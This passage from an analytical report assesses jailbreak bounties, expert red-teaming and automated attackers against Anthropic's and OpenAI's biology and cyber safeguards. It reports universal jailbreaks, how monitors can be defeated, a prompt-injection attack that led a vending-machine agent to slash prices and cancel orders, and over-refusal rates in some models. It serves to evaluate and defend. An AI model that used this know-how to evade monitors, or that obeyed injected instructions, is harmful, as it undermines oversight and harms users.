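| Claude Opus 4, second version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

In the contest in the third row, bounty testers sent 569,000 queries without finding a technique that got the system to answer everything. But Anthropic discloses in a footnote that expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result was accurate, but it did not show that the system had no universal jailbreak.

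The footnote is also some of the best evidence that specialists and automated search can find what a paid crowd misses. Anthropic does not name the experts or say how long they took. It thanks UK AISI, US CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions of its classifiers, but any link between them and this finding is a guess. The finding is only one case, and the experts may have had information or access that the contestants lacked.

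Anthropic compares the four systems by high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, which fell from 0.019 in the first round to 0.005 in the last. It describes the last system, on Sonnet 4.5, as the most robust. That may well be true, but the evidence is weak because the last round found only one high-risk vulnerability. If the Sonnet 4.5 system had been as vulnerable as the second system on Opus 4, 198,000 queries would have turned up at most one high-risk vulnerability about 48 percent of the time. If it had been as vulnerable as the system on Sonnet 3.7, the chance would have been about 12 percent. Both figures treat queries as independent, but one person may send thousands of similar ones, so the true uncertainty is greater.

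Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two rounds. It gave testers sample questions with their rubrics, replaced four of the eight questions and raised the reward for answering all eight. It also added a 5 percent bonus for each answer with at least three quarters of the usual detail, which partly corrected the weak incentive in the first contest. Most of these changes should have helped or motivated the testers, which makes the later results more impressive, though the new questions could have been harder or easier than the old ones.

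### OpenAI's missing results

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, has a short section on OpenAI's biology bounty but no results, because the company published it on 23 April 2026, the day applications opened. OpenAI's stated aim was to learn whether a reproducible universal jailbreak exists after deployment, so that it could quickly fix any that testers found.

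When OpenAI made the program permanent in July 2026, it described the new reward and the models covered but gave no results for GPT-5.5. Its notices for the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 contests also give no results, since OpenAI wrote them before testing began. OpenAI doesn't seem to have later announced a winner, or a contest that ended without one, though it may have reported an outcome somewhere less prominent.

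The testers can't supply the missing information because OpenAI bound them with an NDA. Their silence isn't evidence that nobody succeeded, since a winner would have to stay silent too. It would be some evidence if hundreds of people were free to talk and none claimed a success.

Readers therefore can't tell whether GPT-5.5 withstood months of skilled attack or failed in the first week, whether OpenAI's fixes worked, or how its safeguards compare with Anthropic's. The higher reward doesn't help, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody could win or because the winning reports proved valuable.

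Other outside testing of GPT-5.5 before its release only partly makes up for this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, examined two early versions in April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It found that the models consistently recognised high-risk requests and refused to give detailed practical help. But according to OpenAI, SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks and remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards, which is what a bounty is meant to test.

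Even if OpenAI said that nobody had won, that would mean little without a record of how many people tried and for how long. For a tester who expects the search for a universal jailbreak to take 100 hours, with a 10 percent chance of success, a $25,000 prize is worth $2,500 on average, or $25 an hour. Someone with better-paid work might reasonably decline. OpenAI could publish that record, along with how far the best testers got, without helping an attacker much.

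### Not found, nonexistent or expensive to find

Companies and their critics often fail to distinguish three claims about jailbreaks. One is that nobody found a universal jailbreak in a particular test. This claim is about a documented result, and it holds for the first contest by that contest's own standard.

No contest can establish the much stronger claim that no universal jailbreak exists, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Anthropic does not make this claim for its classifiers. The experts' success against the second Opus 4 system shows how easily it can be wrong to conclude that no universal jailbreak exists because testers found none.

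A company's safety case depends on the claim that finding a universal jailbreak takes a lot of effort. A contest can provide evidence for this claim, and one with a few hard-won successes may provide better evidence than one with none, because the successes show how much effort was needed.

But there are at least two ways to calculate that figure, and they give very different answers. The four people or teams who fully beat the Sonnet 3.7 system reported an average of 27 hours each. In the demo, all participants together worked about 3,700 hours for one universal jailbreak. The first figure leaves out everyone who worked just as long and found nothing, while the second includes many people who never had much chance. An attacker with no special talent should expect to need something closer to the second. A group that could recruit someone as good as the winners might need something closer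 to the first, which is very little time for people prepared to spend months on a weapon.

Attackers would also face obstacles that contestants didn't, especially account bans and the lack of a grader. OpenAI, like Anthropic, expects attackers to need repeated help, and it argues in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that frequent refusals and bans would hinder them. OpenAI also reports an early result in which its safeguards caught 93.5 percent of the key prompts that red teamers used in six tasks meant to represent new kinds of biological threat.

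An average detection rate is a poor guide to how the safeguards would do against a universal jailbreak, because the misses are unlikely to be random when an attacker has one. If the safeguards did miss 6.5 percent of prompts at random, an attacker whose project took ten prompts would have less than a one in 100 billion chance of getting them all through.

Using a jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Anthropic tested two techniques on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of them correctly, but it answered 49 percent correctly with one technique and 32.3 percent with the other. The size of the gap between the two techniques is worrying because, as Anthropic points out, it suggests that someone could find another that reduces the model's ability less.

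Anthropic has tried to estimate what its first contest implied for a real weapons project. The best tester got six detailed answers out of ten, so Anthropic assumed that an attacker would have a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and would otherwise get only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a project would then be about 0.6 percent. Anthropic concludes that the safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude, but stresses that the estimate is only illustrative.

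The caution is justified because the model treats the steps as equally hard and independent of one another, while some questions in the contest were several times easier to get answered than others. An attacker whose difficult steps happened to match the easy questions would get much more help than the model predicts. The model also leaves out other sources of help, such as textbooks, colleagues or a rival company's AI, which could supply the answers that Claude withheld.

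Anyone who gets a universal jailbreak from the person who found it, or from a public forum, can also use it without spending the 27 hours it took to find, until the company notices and manages to block it.

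## Whether the same testers are used again

The clearest published case of an AI company reusing specialist testers is OpenAI's 2025 test of the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the product, describes 16 members of the company's Red Teaming Network who tried to get past those safeguards. All 16 had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier biosafety red teams for OpenAI.

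OpenAI doesn't say how many former testers it asked or how many had stopped taking part, so we can't tell from the 16 who returned whether most testers come back or do this only once.

### How outsiders tested ChatGPT agent

OpenAI gave the 16 testers a pre-release version of the agent with the normal web interface and early versions of its safeguards. Each chose a scoring rubric based on the routes to a weapon in OpenAI's threat model, then tried to score as high as possible. The testers sent in 110 submissions that they considered unsafe. They flagged another 69 that they thought were safe but wanted OpenAI to look at, including 25 in which the agent seemed to have refused harmless biology questions.

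Of these 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. (There were also 16 testers, by coincidence.) In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem before release or decided after a manual review that its policy allowed the content. OpenAI does not say how many cases fell into each group, so the number of real failures may be well below 16. It also does not say whether any of the cases involved a universal jailbreak, which the campaign was looking for.

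FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested the agent separately for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so an attacker who defeated the monitor might defeat the whole system. But it thought monitoring this way was more robust than checking only the final answer. It also found the agent more resistant to jailbreaks involving biology than comparable models it had tested.

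UK AISI found the most serious problems. Over four rounds of testing, while OpenAI was patching the system, its testers identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI reports that it patched all seven.

| Testers | What they had access to | Time spent | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Red Teaming Network members | Pre-release web version with early safeguards | Not published | 179 submissions, 16 of them above the risk threshold |
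| FAR.AI | Not described | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | Prototypes, the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text | Four rounds, hours not published | Seven universal attacks |

Press accounts have mixed these results together. VentureBeat, for instance, attributed FAR.AI's 40 hours to the 16 network members and credited the same team with the seven universal attacks. This suggests that a small group of freelancers broke the system seven times in a week's work, which makes the network look far more productive than it does in OpenAI's own account.

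Ranking the three groups by their findings would also be a mistake, because they had different access, only one has a published number of hours, and a submission above a risk threshold is not the same as a universal attack.

For another part of the testing, OpenAI needed people who knew little about biology, because it wanted to know whether the agent would help a novice. It first tried out the method on network members without a biosafety background. A vendor then supplied contractors trained in other technical fields. Participants took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with ChatGPT agent. On one subject the average score was 50.5 percent with the agent and 44.7 percent without it. On the other it was 36.9 percent with the agent and 37.8 percent without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only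 a large effect. It found none, but it could easily have missed a small one. Someone who has already taken such a quiz is less of a novice the next time, so a company needs new people for each of these studies.

OpenAI also used its testers to check its account enforcement. It ran two days of their traffic through its normal review process, which flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. That is encouraging, but the testers probably had little reason to hide their activity, while a real attacker might work slowly and use several accounts.

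### What UK AISI could see

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they deliberately did not tie the work to a single launch. The earliest rounds used o3, an older OpenAI model, with older defences. By the time the agent was ready, the institute's staff knew a good deal about how OpenAI's safeguards worked and where they had failed.

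The institute's team combined people who knew how to attack AI models with people who knew biosecurity. Few people can both jailbreak a model and judge whether its answer about a pathogen is useful. An institute can have both kinds of specialist work together, whereas a bounty contestant working alone needs both skills or has to find a partner.

OpenAI gave the team prototypes of its safeguards, internal guidance on what counted as biological misuse, and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. The team could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI set up special configurations in response to the testers' requests or results. It switched off some defences so that they could examine the others separately, and it turned off account bans.

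Contestants in the ChatGPT agent bounty had much less to work with than UK AISI. OpenAI required them to have an existing ChatGPT account and to find a prompt that worked from a clean chat. Its announcement didn't offer them internal policies, unguarded models or a view of the monitor's reasoning. When an attempt failed, contestants would usually have had to guess whether the model itself had refused or another defence had blocked the attempt, which UK AISI could often look up.

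UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. This count is broader than the seven universal attacks because it also covers the work on GPT-5 and may include lesser flaws. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, or retrain classifiers. UK AISI found several configuration errors that let harmful material into or out of the system without triggering moderation. Such errors are easy to miss when testing a model on its own because they lie in how the company has connected the parts.

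OpenAI reports that towards the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. An ordinary attacker who triggered that many flags would probably lose their account before finishing. UK AISI's team didn't face this risk, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often an outsider would succeed. The number of flags is more informative, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

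Persistence also helped US CAISI, which was looking for ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT agent rather than biological jailbreaks. Its staff used early access to learn how the system worked, then returned to attack the released version. They found two flaws that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A contestant paid only for results might well have given up when the flaws looked harmless.

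OpenAI concludes that continuing collaborations can "go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". The company has an interest in praising a partnership it chose, but the record supports the claim.

### Names that come back

OpenAI invited a vetted list of testers to its first biology bounty in July 2025. That list must have come from earlier work, most likely the network and the biosafety projects that the 16 had served on. The announcements for GPT-5 that September and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 mentioned a list in the same words, so OpenAI has kept such a list, or at least reused the wording, for nine months or more.

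People who had applied to test ChatGPT agent apparently had to apply again for GPT-5. When OpenAI made the program permanent in July 2026, it excused all past GPT-5.5 applicants from reapplying. This makes it easier for past testers to return, but the exemption also covers applicants OpenAI had never accepted.

The lists of testers whom OpenAI has thanked by name allow a more direct check. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* names 41 people. *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, names 25. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names 97 people and three organisations. The lists overlap as follows.

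| Earlier list | Later list | Names on both | Share of the earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4V | 3 | 7% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 2 | 5% |
| GPT-4V | GPT-4o | 7 to 10 | 28% to 40% |

The last row gives a range because some names differ slightly between lists. Matthew Groh on one list is presumably Matt Groh on the other, and "Alexa W" may be Alexa Wehsener. Nobody appears on all three lists.

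Between a quarter and two fifths of the GPT-4V testers also tested GPT-4o. This can't be chance, because OpenAI could have chosen from many thousands of qualified people. But only 9 to 12 of the 97 GPT-4o testers had appeared on either earlier list, so about nine in ten were new by this measure.

Some of this turnover was deliberate. Ahmad and colleagues write that each model needs a different mix of testers and that the ideal mix may vary by profession, education, age, gender, location and language. GPT-4o could hold spoken conversations, so OpenAI needed people with many languages and accents. Skill at finding chemistry problems in GPT-4 would not have helped much with that. The overall overlap could therefore be low even if the same core group of biology testers kept returning.

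The lists aren't enough to confirm that such a core existed, because they don't give each person's field and are incomplete. OpenAI said it had engaged more than 50 experts on GPT-4 but named only 41, and for GPT-4o it thanked three organisations without naming their staff individually. People who work on biological weapons may have better reasons than most to stay anonymous. All three lists predate the biology bounties, so they can't be used to tell whether contestants return.

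Returning testers know the system, but a company may learn less from them each time. OpenAI fixes what its testers find, so its defences gradually become tailored to their habits. If the same 16 people tried again and failed, the safeguards might have become strong in general, or OpenAI might only have blocked the things these people tend to try. Testing with newcomers helps to show which is true. It makes sense to use both groups, as OpenAI roughly does by combining invitations with open applications.

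### What the work pays

Anthropic paid out $55,000 in its February 2025 contest, or just under $15 for each of the roughly 3,700 hours that participants worked. The true average was probably lower, because Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, gave that estimate of the hours on 9 February, before the contest had ended (The Decoder, 2025). If participants kept up the same pace on the seventh day, they worked about 4,300 hours in total, for an average of less than $13 an hour.

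That is slightly less than Anthropic paid crowdworkers in 2022 to try to make its models say offensive things, a much easier task than the contest. Those workers earned at least $15 to $19 an hour at ten or more conversations an hour, the pace Ganguli and colleagues reported.

Four entrants shared the contest's prize money and the other 335 recorded participants got nothing, so nobody earned $15 an hour. It would be optimistic to count the unpaid participants as a workforce, although some will have enjoyed the puzzle or wanted to learn, and a week of evenings is not much to lose. Most contestants don't win, and someone who has spent two months on a biology bounty and earned nothing has less reason to come back than someone who won.

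Paying only the first person to succeed makes this worse. Consider again the tester with a 10 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours, who would average $25 an hour if OpenAI paid $25,000 to everyone who found one. Now suppose that 50 equally good testers enter and only the first success earns the prize. With n testers, a chance p for each and a prize V, each can expect

V × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n.

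With these figures, that is about $500, or $5 an hour. At least one of the 50 testers will almost certainly succeed, so in effect they share a single prize.

Doubling the prize raises the expected wage in this example to $10 an hour. Paying every finder the original $25,000 would raise it to $25 an hour. In its July 2026 notice, OpenAI offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer mentions being first. If OpenAI made that change deliberately, it could matter more to testers than the doubled prize did.

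There is a reasonable case for the older rule. In the example, about five of the 50 testers would succeed on average, so paying every successful tester would cost about $125,000, and several might submit the same trick. Anthropic's rule of paying only for new universal jailbreaks avoids paying for the same flaw twice, but a tester can still go unpaid because somebody else reported the flaw first. Partial awards like those in Anthropic's first contest spread the money among more people, but OpenAI's are discretionary, so a tester can't count on them.

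Paying testers by the hour removes most of their financial risk, because they earn the same for a week of careful work whether or not it succeeds. The company can also record how much effort went into a failed attempt. But it must choose testers well beforehand, because it also pays those who turn out to be slow or unimaginative.

OpenAI's hourly pay for testers is unknown. Ahmad and colleagues call for fair compensation but give no rates. They list it with mental health support and informed consent as ways to protect testers, because they say thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can reduce productivity or cause psychological harm. Those effects would drive some testers away even if the pay were good.

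Testers also get to see new models early, which may be worth more than the fee to a scientist who studies AI. Ahmad and colleagues worry that this access gives outside testers with research or business interests an unfair advantage. A company that shares this worry has a reason to rotate its testers, but its testers would then be less experienced.

### One company's pool, a shared pool and a government pool

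A company's own pool of testers is useful only to that company. OpenAI has one for biology, and the 16 returning experts show that it has brought testers back at least once. The pool is probably small. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three safeguard campaigns, not counting UK AISI's work. If each tester gave only 10 hours a year, as the network's founding terms suggested some might, those campaigns would have needed more than 500 people for a year. OpenAI must have got far more time from some testers, hired many through vendors, or both. It doesn't say which, though that would largely show how much experience the company has built up.

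Anthropic probably has a similar pool, since it moved participants from one bounty round to the next. But it has not published their names or said how many stayed. For both companies, there is better evidence that specialists return than that bounty contestants do.

Evidence of repeat use is easier to find for specialist organisations, which can work for several companies. SecureBio assessed ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. FAR.AI has tested OpenAI's agent and Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI thanked METR and Apollo Research for their work on GPT-4o in 2024 and still listed them as outside testers in 2025.

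Unlike a company's private list, a shared pool also lets testers compare models across companies. FAR.AI could say that ChatGPT agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models only because it had tested those models too. A contestant bound by one company's NDA would struggle to make such a comparison in public.

These organisations do several jobs, and not all of them involve breaking safeguards. Gryphon Scientific helped OpenAI write questions about producing biological weapons. Experts from Signature Science tested whether a version of the agent without safeguards could help design new threats, and found no significant improvement over existing resources. Eight members of SecureBio also examined a version without safeguards, and two SecureBio virologists spent about 10 hours testing its knowledge and which topics it would discuss. Most of this work measures what an attacker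 could gain once the safeguards have failed. Fewer firms have a record of defeating biological safeguards than the number of names in a system card suggests.

Hiring the same organisation again does not guarantee the same testers, because its best tester may have left since the last contract. The organisation may still have that person's notes and tools, which an AI company loses when a freelancer stops responding.

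Platforms such as HackerOne are a weaker kind of shared pool of testers. HackerOne hosted Twitter's bias contest in 2021 and Anthropic's bounties three years later, so its systems for recruiting and paying people clearly carried over. There is no published evidence that the same people entered both, and little reason to expect it, since a biology bounty requires different skills from finding bias in a photo-cropping tool.

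The evidence for lasting capacity is strongest for the government institutes. UK AISI worked on successive versions of OpenAI's defences for several months and has also tested Anthropic's classifiers. US CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year by September 2025. Their staff are paid whether or not they find a jailbreak, so they can spend a month building a tool or following up a flaw that looks useless. They can also use what they learn at one company when they test another's systems, as far as their agreements allow.

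However, most of the public information about this work comes from the companies, and these accounts don't cover staff turnover at either institute. The agreements are also voluntary, so OpenAI decides whether to give UK AISI's testers an unreleased model or let them see the monitor's reasoning. Without that access, the testers would have to work much as bounty contestants do.

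## Whether methods carry over to new models and new dangers

A company can keep using testers' findings after the testers leave. OpenAI, for example, turned testers' prompts for DALL-E 3 into automated tests. This approach works only partly for biological weapons, because judging the answers takes an expert.

### From a tester's prompt to an automated test

Suppose a tester gets DALL-E 3 to make a realistic picture of ballot boxes burning outside a polling station. (The example is invented, but testers did find gaps involving misleading images.) The tester records the prompt and the result and rates how serious the problem is. Staff then decide whether OpenAI's policy forbids the picture. Ahmad and colleagues call this step a key challenge, because sometimes no policy applies and the company has to write one or decide how it wants the model to behave before anyone can judge the result.

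The prompt is then used to generate machine-written variants, which in this example might change the town, the election or the wording. The score is the share of variants that the language model handling requests before they reach DALL-E 3 refuses or rewrites acceptably, as judged by a GPT-4 classifier. After the next change to the system, staff can rerun the same requests to see whether the score is different.

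Testers also show a company what to measure. People testing GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Automated tests would probably have missed this, since nobody had thought to check for it. OpenAI then built an evaluation that detects when the model drifts from its preset voice, and used the testers' varied voices and accents to check whether the model performed and refused equally well for different speakers.

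The classifier that does the grading can mislead the company. Suppose that 2 percent of requests really do get a forbidden picture through, and that the classifier catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 3 percent of the acceptable results. The measured failure rate is then

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.7 percent,

more than twice the true rate. If a repair halves the true rate to 1 percent, the measured rate falls only to 3.9 percent, and a large improvement looks like a small one. The remedy is for people to check a sample of the classifier's labels by hand, which is easy when the subject is burning ballot boxes.

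### What changes when the subject is biology

Checking labels by hand is much more expensive in biology, where it takes a specialist. At five minutes per answer, a specialist would need about 83 hours to check 1,000 answers, and would have to check more whenever a new model gave kinds of answers the classifier had not processed before.

OpenAI avoids much of this cost by testing whether the model refuses, which is easier to judge than whether an answer would work. Its biology refusal test uses prompts from red teaming and real use, as well as machine-written ones. The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Dual-use" requests could serve either legitimate research or a weapons project.

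| Model | Safe response to severe requests | Safe response to dual-use requests | No needless refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

A single testing campaign could not have produced this comparison. It shows that GPT-5.4 did well on dangerous requests partly by refusing so broadly that it also rejected about three in ten harmless ones. It also shows that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than the model it replaced, which OpenAI acknowledges in the system card. The test covers only the models' own refusals, not the classifiers and monitoring around them.

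SecureBio ran a similar test on two successive OpenAI models with safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 percent compared with 99 percent. A panel of AI models classified evasive answers as refusals or non-refusals. SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that non-refusals can vary considerably in risk. The answers to the 17 percent of requests that Astra's safeguards didn't refuse might therefore be mostly harmless or include a few dangerous ones, and someone who knows the subject would have to check.

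Anthropic's rubrics carry over better because they score what an answer contains. But reused rubrics will still score long answers too highly, which a contestant may learn to exploit in the next round.

Specialists spend less time if they check the test in advance instead of checking every result. Experts in biology and cybersecurity, along with OpenAI's own staff, validated the conversations that OpenAI uses to measure its misuse monitor. The company can then rerun the test on each model with little extra work.

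The same tests work on new models as long as the danger stays the same. OpenAI designed its biology tests mainly around a novice trying to obtain a known pathogen. To prepare for models that might help an expert create a new one, the company held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, who helped it decide which steps of such a project to test. Some of the older questions will presumably still be useful, but they can't measure a model's help with work they don't cover.

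### How Anthropic redesigned its classifiers

Anthropic used its testers' findings to change its defences. Its first-generation classifiers judged a user's request and the model's answer separately. Testing after the early contests exposed two broad families of attack that exploited this separation by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It more than halved the number of successful attempts by human red teamers but increased computing costs by 50 percent.

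Anthropic then made changes mainly to reduce that cost. A classifier that needs little compute now screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first classifier can flag many harmless conversations without annoying users. Anthropic reduced the compute further by using a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity the model already produces when it answers.

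The finished system adds about 1 percent to computing costs, compared with 23.7 percent for the first generation. During a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, or about 500 in a million. The original classifiers would have added about 3,800 refusals per million harmless requests.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Sonnet 4.5 and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. If they found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as contestants in the public demo, who found one in about 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 1,700 hours about 63 percent of the time. The new system's testers were probably more skilled than the demo's contestants, which makes their failure stronger evidence, but nobody knows how much stronger.

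Human testers showed that judging the two halves of a conversation separately was a mistake. The solution to the cost problem came from Anthropic's research into how models work internally, so only part of the improvement can be credited to the bounties.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused 28 of the jailbreaks to measure how much ability Claude models keep when jailbroken. The 28 included bounty submissions and attacks developed by British and American government testers.

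### Automated search and UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work.

A search on this scale needs an automatic way to score each attempt. OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that software can score. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6 percent of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0 percent with the best universal jailbreak the search had found, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned on, an attacker using that jailbreak could still complete 10 percent of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure for that jailbreak fell to zero.

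The zero applies to one jailbreak, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model searches for vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them, and seemed to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

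As in the tests of ChatGPT agent, UK AISI had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack, including immediate feedback from the classifiers. Work that took the institute a few hours might therefore take an outsider weeks. OpenAI does not say whether the institute's testers attacked the system before or after the repairs that followed the automated search. Even so, the search seems unlikely to have found most of the possible jailbreaks in its 700,000 GPU hours, since people could still find new universal ones so quickly.

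UK AISI had also broken the cyber safeguards of the previous model, GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. The institute's ability to break OpenAI's cyber safeguards therefore carried over from one model to the next, though the same jailbreak may not have worked on both.

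Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. They had similar access and combined human work with automated tools. OpenAI says they did not have to start from scratch with each new model because they had worked on earlier launches. It also says it addressed all their findings before launch, but does not say how many were universal jailbreaks.

### What automated attackers do better than people

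OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers still often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. A company could use such attackers to check for known weaknesses but could not expect them to find many new ones.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that the company trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for causing a failure, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting its attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

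Most of the published results are about prompt injection. In a copy of an existing prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, while human red teamers succeeded in 13 percent. An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of attack that worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

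GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order.

These results come from tasks where success is easy to verify, because the attacker can check whether the price changed. It can therefore make thousands of attempts and learn from each. A biology jailbreak gives it much less reliable feedback. An attacker model rewarded by an automatic grader may learn to satisfy the grader without getting a useful answer, as some human contestants did in Anthropic's first contest. The 84 percent result is strong evidence that software can outperform people at prompt injection, but it does not show which would be better at getting sound laboratory advice from a guarded model.

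### What the newer tests of GPT-6 Astra add

OpenAI has since used GPT-Red in its biology tests as well. To test Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI had GPT-Red and other attacker models write a fixed set of jailbreaks against its earlier models. OpenAI reports that Astra, without its surrounding safeguards, refused 97.3 percent of the jailbreaks in the high-risk biology category, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

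The gap exaggerates the improvement because the attackers wrote the prompts specifically to beat older models, and such prompts can fail on a new model even if it is no harder to jailbreak. OpenAI acknowledges this. It also took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's habits.

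A 97.3 percent refusal rate would also be poor protection against a persistent attacker. If an attacker had 100 such prompts and each had an independent 2.7 percent chance of working, at least one would work about 94 percent of the time. OpenAI's other jailbreak test accounts for this by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a given budget. The attackers in that test can adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and OpenAI based them on its staff's red-teaming exercises. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

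The most direct way to check past repairs is regression testing, which means rerunning old attacks on a new system to see whether any work again. OpenAI found no material regressions in the historical jailbreaks it tried on Astra. Cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported earlier no longer produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into attacks. Systematic variations on them also failed. But new automated searches found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI had to repair those too.

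OpenAI put one measured part of the automated work on Astra at 200,000 GPU hours. That figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, which OpenAI says have become more efficient, so it does not show that the company searched less hard than it had for GPT-5.6.

Four private organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying attack had to get the model to do things that policy forbids and still do them well. The four groups' lack of success is the best published sign so far that OpenAI's own searches now leave less for outsiders to find. However, OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no result from UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round. Without one, it is unclear whether Astra is much harder to break or was just tested by less skilled attackers.

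### From biology to cybersecurity

The defences have moved between subjects more easily than the tests have. OpenAI uses the same monitor design for biology and cybersecurity, in which a fast classifier detects the subject and a slower model decides whether to block the answer. In OpenAI's test conversations for GPT-5.6, the monitor caught 94.8 percent of high-risk cases in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity test set may have been harder, so the gap does not prove that the design works less well for cybersecurity.

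Anthropic seems to have made a similar move. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 use a probe to screen all traffic and a trained classifier to judge whatever the probe flags. Anthropic developed the same arrangement to guard against CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

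The rules about what to block had to change much more because, as Anthropic explains, whether a cybersecurity request is legitimate often depends on who is asking. NeuralTrust reports that Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, since developers need to check their own programs, but blocks the same search in compiled software, where it is more likely to help an attacker. Anthropic can lift some of the blocks for defenders it has vetted. Whether an answer counts as a safeguard failure may therefore depend on who receives it, and a fixed list of forbidden questions can't account for this unless it also specifies who is asking.

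A cyber test may also need to record which model gave the answer. According to Anthropic, when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detected cyber use, they passed the conversation to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An answer alone therefore didn't show that a jailbreak had worked, because it could have come from the weaker model.

Grading is easier in cybersecurity, however. Software can test an exploit by running it, but nobody can safely test instructions for making a pathogen by following them. This probably explains why OpenAI reported the effect of its best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 on cyber tasks but gave no comparable figure for biology.

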